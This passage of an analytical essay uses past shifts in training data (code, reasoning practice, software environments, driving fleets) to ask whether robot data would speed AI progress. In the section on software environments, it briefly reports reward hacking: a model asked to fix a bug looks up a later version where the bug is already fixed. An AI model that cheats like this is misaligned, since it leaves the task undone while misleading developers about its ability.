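A general model would have to become much faster and more precise to replace specialised ones entirely. On RoboDojo, Astra needed 55 minutes of computation for 8 to 76 seconds of movement, so it would have to be roughly 40 to 400 times faster to keep up with the robot. Faster chips and smaller models could close much of that gap. Developers might also use Astra to produce training data for a small model that runs on the robot, which is one of the uses Williams expects. Robots would then still have specialised models, but these would have learned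 some of their skills from a general one.

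## What earlier changes in training data did to the pace of AI

Developers have changed what AI learns from several times. They mixed program code into the text, had models practise on problems with checkable answers, and built copies of everyday software for models to work in. Meanwhile, driverless car companies gathered enormous amounts of data from the road. These changes are the closest available evidence on whether a new source of data would speed AI up. One of them, which didn't involve a body, was followed by a large and lasting acceleration.

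### Code

Developers put code into the training data even of models that weren't meant for programming, because many believed it improved reasoning in general. Meta raised the share of code from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3, according to Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*

In an early experiment that seemed to confirm the belief, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on text and code beat a text-only model with 13 billion parameters on reasoning tasks (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*). But *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) points out that the smaller model had trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens against 26.5 billion.

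Petty and colleagues controlled for the amount of training data in very small models, with 374 million parameters. In some runs, they replaced part of the text with code. In others, they added code and compared the result with a model given the same amount of extra text. Code improved arithmetic and the translation of sentences into logical notation, but it made the models worse at general knowledge and at working out what a speaker meant to imply.

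Aryabumi and colleagues got a more positive result. Their best method trained a model first on equal parts code and text, then mostly on text. It scored 8.2% higher than a text-only model on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% higher on knowledge. These gains are relative, so a reasoning score of 50 would become about 54. By the same measure, the gain from images in Wu and colleagues' controlled experiment was about 1.3%. Code is therefore a much better precedent for spillover than anything researchers have found in pictures or robot recordings.

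The most recent experiment complicates this. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, drew on a collection of 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from pages that mix code with explanations. They trained models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the total amount of training the same. Including the programs improved programming, as one would expect, but lowered mathematics scores by 14% on average. The loss was concentrated in the harder tests:

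| Mathematics test | Effect of including standalone programs |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% |
| CollegeMath | −12.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | −22.6% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% |

These losses don't mean that code damages reasoning, because Zhao and colleagues replaced the programs they removed with more of everything else, including mathematics. The model without the programs had therefore trained on more mathematics. Both models also kept the pages that mix code with explanations, which Zhao and colleagues think may account for some of the gains that earlier researchers credited to code. They also tested replacing some of the mathematical text with text containing more explicit reasoning steps. Mathematics scores rose by 17.6% on average, and programming scores fell by only about 1%.

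If robot data works the same way, a language model may learn very little from a log of joint angles and more from a recording in which someone explains what they are doing and why. This is only an analogy, but developers could test the idea cheaply by adding narration to recordings they already have.

It is hard to tell whether code changed the pace of progress, because developers were already training on it before 2023, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that scores on its capability index are very uncertain before then. Meta's increase in code allows a rough comparison. The largest Llama 2 model scored 113.6 in July 2023, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 122.6 nine months later, but Meta had also used far more training data of every kind. The scores of record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 roughly follow a straight line, with no jump that could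 be attributed to code.

### Practice on checkable problems

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Their developers had trained them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, so the new data was the models' own attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek later published scores for a reasoning model, R1, alongside its ordinary model, V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these results:

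| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (American school competition) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school competition) | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The comparison probably understates the effect of reasoning training, because V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes.

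The trend lines that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models with and without reasoning training give these figures before rounding:

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index per year | 6.4 points | 14.2 points |
| Height of the line on September 12, 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |

The trend jumped by 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate, and then became steeper. Each year after the jump brought as much progress as about 27 months had before, a gain of roughly 15 months a year.

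By AI Impacts' standard, nine months is a tiny discontinuity. Ten years of progress at the old rate would have been 64 points. But the effect of the steeper slope adds up over time. If the old trend had continued, the best model in November 2026 would have scored about 146. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about four years ahead of that trend. Anyone who had planned around the old trend would have been badly wrong, even though no single release was years ahead of the one before it. If embodied data ever makes AI much more capable, it may well do so in the same way, through faster progress rather than one large jump.

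### Was it the data or the computing power?

The timing is less clear than the two lines suggest. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, found that the index accelerated from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly dates the faster trend to February or March 2024 and notes that several models on it did not use long chains of reasoning. The later analysis avoids this problem partly because Epoch AI defines every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

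Epoch AI compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted data held back from the fit. Two separate lines did best on three of four measures of capability, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for a particular date or cause.

More computing power during training doesn't explain the change. Epoch AI used older models to estimate how scores rise with training compute. It then calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, and around ten times as much across three tests of science and mathematics. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training. OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the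 index.

The computing power a model uses while answering explains a good deal more of the improvement. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and this extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI compared that model with and without extended thinking and attributed about half of the improvement to the thinking. Because the gains multiply, a tenfold gain would split into roughly threefold from the training and threefold from the thinking.

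Users have to pay for the extra thinking every time they ask a question, so the half of the gain that comes from it is less like a permanent rise in ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* counters that the price of any given level of performance falls quickly, and that reinforcement learning also lets models do things that no amount of extra thinking had made possible. The two halves are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of thought well.

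The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. A fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning training. Reasoning models had little advantage at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

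Even with these doubts, this is the best evidence that a new kind of training data can change the pace of AI. It fits Silver and Sutton's prediction that experience would take AI beyond what it could learn from human data. But it is a poor guide to the effect of robot data, because a robot's attempts are slower and harder to score, and they teach skills that the index doesn't measure.

### Software as a training ground

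Developers have since moved from isolated problems to whole software environments. An environment specifies what a model can do, such as clicking a button or running a program, and what happens when it does. Each task has an instruction and a way to grade the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, describe a copy of Airbnb in which a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and a spreadsheet program in which it has to build a table of revenue by region.

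SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that a basic copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT agent. A faithful copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between half a million and five million tasks. It would also cover the labour for about 19 million hours of robot teleoperation, at the $53 an hour implied by Zetta-RSR's figures. That is nearly 40 times the amount of data used to train GEN-1. Anthropic could evidently afford a lot of robot data if it expected a better return from it.

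Designing good tasks is hard for reasons that apply to robots too. As in XLand, tasks can't be too easy or too hard, and several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first. Models also find ways to cheat. A model asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program may look up a later version where the bug is already fixed.

There is little public evidence of how well these skills transfer to other tasks. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well as others. But in a small experiment by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, practising mathematics improved reasoning about twice as much as practising programming did.

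The index can't separate the effects of different training data, because developers train on mathematics, code and office software at the same time. It shows no obvious second bend up to June 2026 as software environments spread. All 13 record-setting reasoning models in that period fall within about two points of a straight line. Claude Fable 5.2 was six points above that line in November, which could be the start of another acceleration or one unusually good model. The new environments may still have kept progress from slowing.

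### Self-driving cars

Driving fleets have probably gathered more embodied data than any other source, since a car can record its camera footage and every movement of the wheel and pedals. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, that is about 18 million hours, or 36 times GEN-1's half a million. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its supervised driving software, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so those miles are weaker evidence of what the software can do alone.

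The results in driving are excellent. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. The 95% figure works out to about three serious crashes instead of 58, so a few more would change the percentage noticeably, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance.

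There seems to be no report that all this driving made an AI system better at anything unrelated to driving. This is weaker evidence against spillover than it seems, because hardly anyone has been in a position to observe it. A driving model takes in camera images and other sensor readings and puts out a path for the car, so it can't be given a mathematics test. It also has to run on a computer in the car and react in a fraction of a second, which keeps it much smaller than a leading language model. Companies generally train their driving models separately, so what those models learn about the world doesn't reach other systems. Most of the miles are also much alike, so more of them teach the model very little.

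The fleets are evidence against the cruder idea that a system becomes generally intelligent once it has enough experience of acting in the world. Eighteen million hours of driving, equal to more than 3,000 years of waking life, produced a system that drives very well but isn't generally intelligent.

### What models had done without a body

By late 2026, models that had learned mainly from text, images and software could do mathematics that very few people can. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

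Models have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that there is no efficient way to calculate a quantity called the permanent from a table of numbers. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The same month brought a proof, produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

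OpenAI's successes are ambiguous evidence about whether AI needs a body, because OpenAI may have included robot recordings in GPT-6 Astra's training. Anthropic's are easier to interpret. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 43% on RiemannBench, a test of research-level mathematics. Yet the same model failed nearly all of Anthropic's simulated kitchen tasks when it controlled the robot arm directly. If its training had included a great deal of robot data, it should have done better. Its mathematical ability evidently didn't depend on first being able to do physical tasks such as putting a plate on a stove.

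This is hard to reconcile with the claim that high intelligence of any kind requires a body. Tan and Jaiswal could answer that they meant general intelligence, and that a system that can't clear a table isn't general. But that is no reason to expect progress in mathematics or coding to stall.

### The best reply

An advocate of embodiment can accept all these results and argue that mathematics is a poor test of whether AI needs a body. Moravec's paradox already suggested that mathematics would be easier for machines than physical work. A proof checker also gives an agent everything it needs to tell whether it is right, and almost no other field has an equivalent. A chemist learns from reactions that fail for reasons nobody wrote down, and an engineer learns from parts that wear out in unexpected places. If a lack of physical experience holds AI back, the effect should show up in work like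 this. Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration may be weaker where answers are hard to check fits this view.

It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that models improve less at work that is hard to grade. Fiction and office work are hard to grade but don't require a body. Models have improved less at fiction, and they still fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's office tests. Better ways of grading such work might improve models more than a robot body would.

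Advocates can also cite the acceleration of 2024 as evidence. Models improved faster once they began to act and see the results, instead of only reading what people had written. By Paolo and colleagues' broad definition, such models are embodied to some degree. This is the strongest part of the advocates' reply, and they may well be right that acting is valuable. But it supports building more software environments and better graders, which developers are already doing, rather than robots.

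Critics have been wrong about a new source of data before, as *Entry #3* was about reinforcement learning in 2025. Sceptics of robot data could be making the same mistake, because most tests of it have used small models. However, reinforcement learning had already doubled DeepSeek's score on a hard mathematics competition by that point, while training on robot recordings has yet to beat a matched control on any non-physical test. Advocates would have a stronger case if they named a non-physical task that models without bodies will keep failing, as Bender and Koller did with the coconut catapult.
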